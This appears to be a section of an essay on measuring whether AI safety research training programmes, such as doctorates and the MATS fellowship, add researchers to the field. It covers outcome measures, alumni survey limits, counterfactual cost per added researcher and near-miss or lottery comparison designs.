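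In oral examinations, nervous students and those working in a second language may do worse than they deserve, and two examiners can disagree about what counts as a good answer. Letting students write notes for ten minutes before they speak would help, as would having both examiners score each answer before they discuss it. Fortnow also suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research, though he suspects that departments would feel queasy about it. A practice interview with an AI system seems harmless and would let students get used to the questions.

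A department shouldn't wait until the end of the doctorate to find out that a student can't answer. A one-hour version at the end of each year would leave time to change the student's project or supervision.

### Five ways to measure a programme

The usual measures of whether a programme was worth its money are completion, placement (the job a student takes on finishing), later publications, employers' ratings and whether graduates stay in the field. Examining every student well would not be enough to show this.

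| Measure | When a five-year doctorate can first report it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Year 5 | Examiners can raise it by passing weak theses |
| Placement | Year 5 or 6 | Depends on the job market and on what counts as an AI safety job |
| Publications | Year 1 or 2 | AI makes papers easy to produce |
| Employers' ratings | Year 6 or 7 | Employers rate only the people they hired |
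| Staying in the field | Year 8 or later | People leave for reasons unrelated to their training |

A programme's job placements can change even when its teaching doesn't. In autumn 2026, most of the universities hiring computer scientists had fairly good finances, while many others were cutting back or had stopped hiring, according to Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026). A department could place fewer new professors that year than the year before even if its graduates were better. Whether graduates stay in the field also depends on employers. The junior researchers who left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute during its hiring freeze did so because of the freeze, not because of poor training.

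Employers' ratings are probably the best evidence of graduates' skill. The MATS fellowship already asks its mentors to rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. A university could ask employers to rate each graduate on the same four criteria a year after the graduate starts work. These ratings would leave out graduates who found no job, so the university should also report its placement rate.

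None of the five measures separates the effects of selection from those of training. Stronger applicants next year would improve placement and publications even if the lectures got worse. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* says that the fellowship's own results partly reflect who applies. The same applies to the graduates of Russell's centre at Berkeley.

### What MATS learned from its alumni

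No university appears to have published a study of outcomes from an AI safety degree programme. The best available evidence comes from MATS, which has studied its own former fellows and so has an interest in favourable results.

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed people who had taken part in its first four programmes, between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. The most recent participants had finished less than a year before the survey, and the earliest about two years before. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Some of the second group may have been between jobs, so the combined 78% may overstate placement.

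The missing replies matter more. Seventy-two people replied, a 46% response rate, so roughly 157 could have answered. About 56 of the 72 reported doing alignment work. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. It is presumably somewhere in the middle, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

MATS also asked what would have happened without the programme. Of those who answered about a publication, 78% thought it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and the most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. One person credited MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. If that is right, it may matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, but it would not show up in a simple count of researchers.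 Others mentioned drawbacks. One former machine learning engineer would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and a doctoral student's absence had slightly strained relations with a supervisor.

A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, of whom MATS analysed 106. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and that their opinions about the programme's effect are not a controlled estimate. Some of the job figures also look wrong. All 15 people from cohort 8.0 are listed at an AI safety organisation and 87% at a frontier AI company, so either the categories overlap or somebody miscoded the answers. That cohort took part in summer 2025, so its members had almost no time to find jobs or publish before the survey.

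When respondents described how they thought MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. Skills were the most common answer, but the other three together had 75 mentions. A better CV helps one applicant beat another, and the field gains little from that if the other applicant would have been nearly as good. It gains more when a programme teaches new skills, or when the employer would otherwise have left the post empty.

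A higher response rate is possible. The AI Safety Field Building Hub, a short-lived outreach project, emailed 86 AI researchers five or six months after one-to-one interviews about AI risk, and 82 replied. Its founder wanted to know how many extra people had become interested enough to do alignment research, but admits never doing a proper impact assessment. Still, a supervisor who has known a student for years should be able to get a reply from them to a short email.

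### Twelve placements, four added researchers

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same students without the programme. Suppose a programme admits 20 students and 12 end up in AI safety jobs. If eight of the 12 would have found such jobs anyway, the programme added four people to the field.

researchers added = graduates in AI safety jobs − those who would have been there anyway = 12 − 8 = 4

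If each doctorate costs $250,000, the average award in Open Philanthropy's 2021 class of fellows, twenty students cost $5 million. That comes to about $417,000 per graduate placed, but $1.25 million per added researcher.

The 12 is a fact that somebody can check, while the eight is a guess. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Would have been there anyway | Researchers added | Cost per added researcher |
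|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | $625,000 |
| 6 | 6 | $833,000 |
| 8 | 4 | $1,250,000 |
| 10 | 2 | $2,500,000 |
| 11 | 1 | $5,000,000 |
| 12 | 0 | No researchers added |

A donor who guessed eight when the truth was ten would underestimate the cost by half. The guess matters most for programmes that select well, because their students have the best alternatives. Suppose a fellowship costs $60,000 a person and places 15 of its 20 fellows. If 14 of them would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship adds one researcher for $1.2 million, about the same as the doctorate, even though it costs a quarter as much per person. If only ten would have, the cost per added researcher falls to $240,000.

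The count also leaves out the time a doctorate takes. Suppose the eight students who didn't need the doctorate would otherwise have gone straight into AI safety jobs, and that a year of doctoral research is worth half a year in a job. Over the 15 years after admission, each of the 12 graduates does the equivalent of 12.5 years of work (2.5 during the five-year doctorate and 10 afterwards), or 150 in total. Without the programme, the eight would have done 15 years each, or 120 in total. The programme therefore adds 30 years of work, rather than the 50 that four extra people would add at 12.5 years each.

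Better training could close that gap, but it would have to make the eight 25% more productive in the ten years after the doctorate to make up for the time they lost. A good supervisor might well achieve this, but a department that counts only placements would not be able to tell.

### Following the people who just missed

A programme can replace the guess of eight with evidence by following applicants it almost admitted. They had similar records to the admitted students and wanted the same training, so their careers show roughly what the admitted students would have done without the programme.

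To compare the students it admits with the applicants it turns down, the programme has to prepare before it makes any admissions decisions. It ranks the applicants, asks each of them what they will do if it turns them down, and gets permission to contact them later. It also writes down what will count as an AI safety job. Three years after the students finish, somebody who doesn't know who got in finds out what job every applicant has, even those who don't answer emails. Many researchers have public profiles, and MATS was already looking up its alumni this way when it published its 2024 survey.

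Suppose 12 of the 20 admitted students have AI safety jobs, compared with eight of the 20 applicants ranked just below them. The best estimate is that the programme added four researchers. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +50 percentage points, so the result is compatible with anything from two researchers lost to ten gained. The comparison is also biased in the programme's favour, since its top students were stronger than anyone it rejected. Comparing only the bottom ten admitted with the next ten would reduce this bias but widen the interval further.

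The study would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 40%. A programme with ten usable people on each side of the line every year would take about ten years to reach that number, and the field could have changed a great deal by then. Five similar programmes using the same definitions could reach it in two years, although they would still have to wait for the students to finish.

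MATS is large enough to try this alone. In summer 2026 it put about 63 people on a waiting list, roughly half as many as received offers. If it traced everyone in both groups, it could measure a difference like the one above to within about 15 percentage points. But each mentor ranked a separate group of applicants, so an applicant who narrowly missed one mentor's cutoff may be stronger than one who narrowly made another's.

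Some rejected applicants also apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of that summer's applicants had applied before. If a quarter of the near misses got in the following year, the comparison would pick up only about three-quarters of the programme's effect. Others would join a different fellowship or start a doctorate. Comparing participants with them would measure what this programme adds to a field that already has other programmes, which is what its donor wants to know, but it would not show whether research training works in general. Rejection may also discourage some people, which would make the programme look better than it is.

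Drawing lots would deal with some of these problems. Suppose the selectors are sure about their first ten choices but can't confidently rank the next 20. They could tell all applicants in advance that some places might be drawn by lot, then fill the remaining ten places at random from those 20. The ten admitted and the ten turned away would differ only by chance before the training, and the programme would lose little, because the selectors had no good reason to prefer one borderline applicant to another. One year's draw would involve far too few people to measure the training's effect, so the programme would have to repeat it and pool the results. Even then, the results would apply only to borderline applicants. The ten who were certain of a place might have gained more from the training, or might not have needed it.
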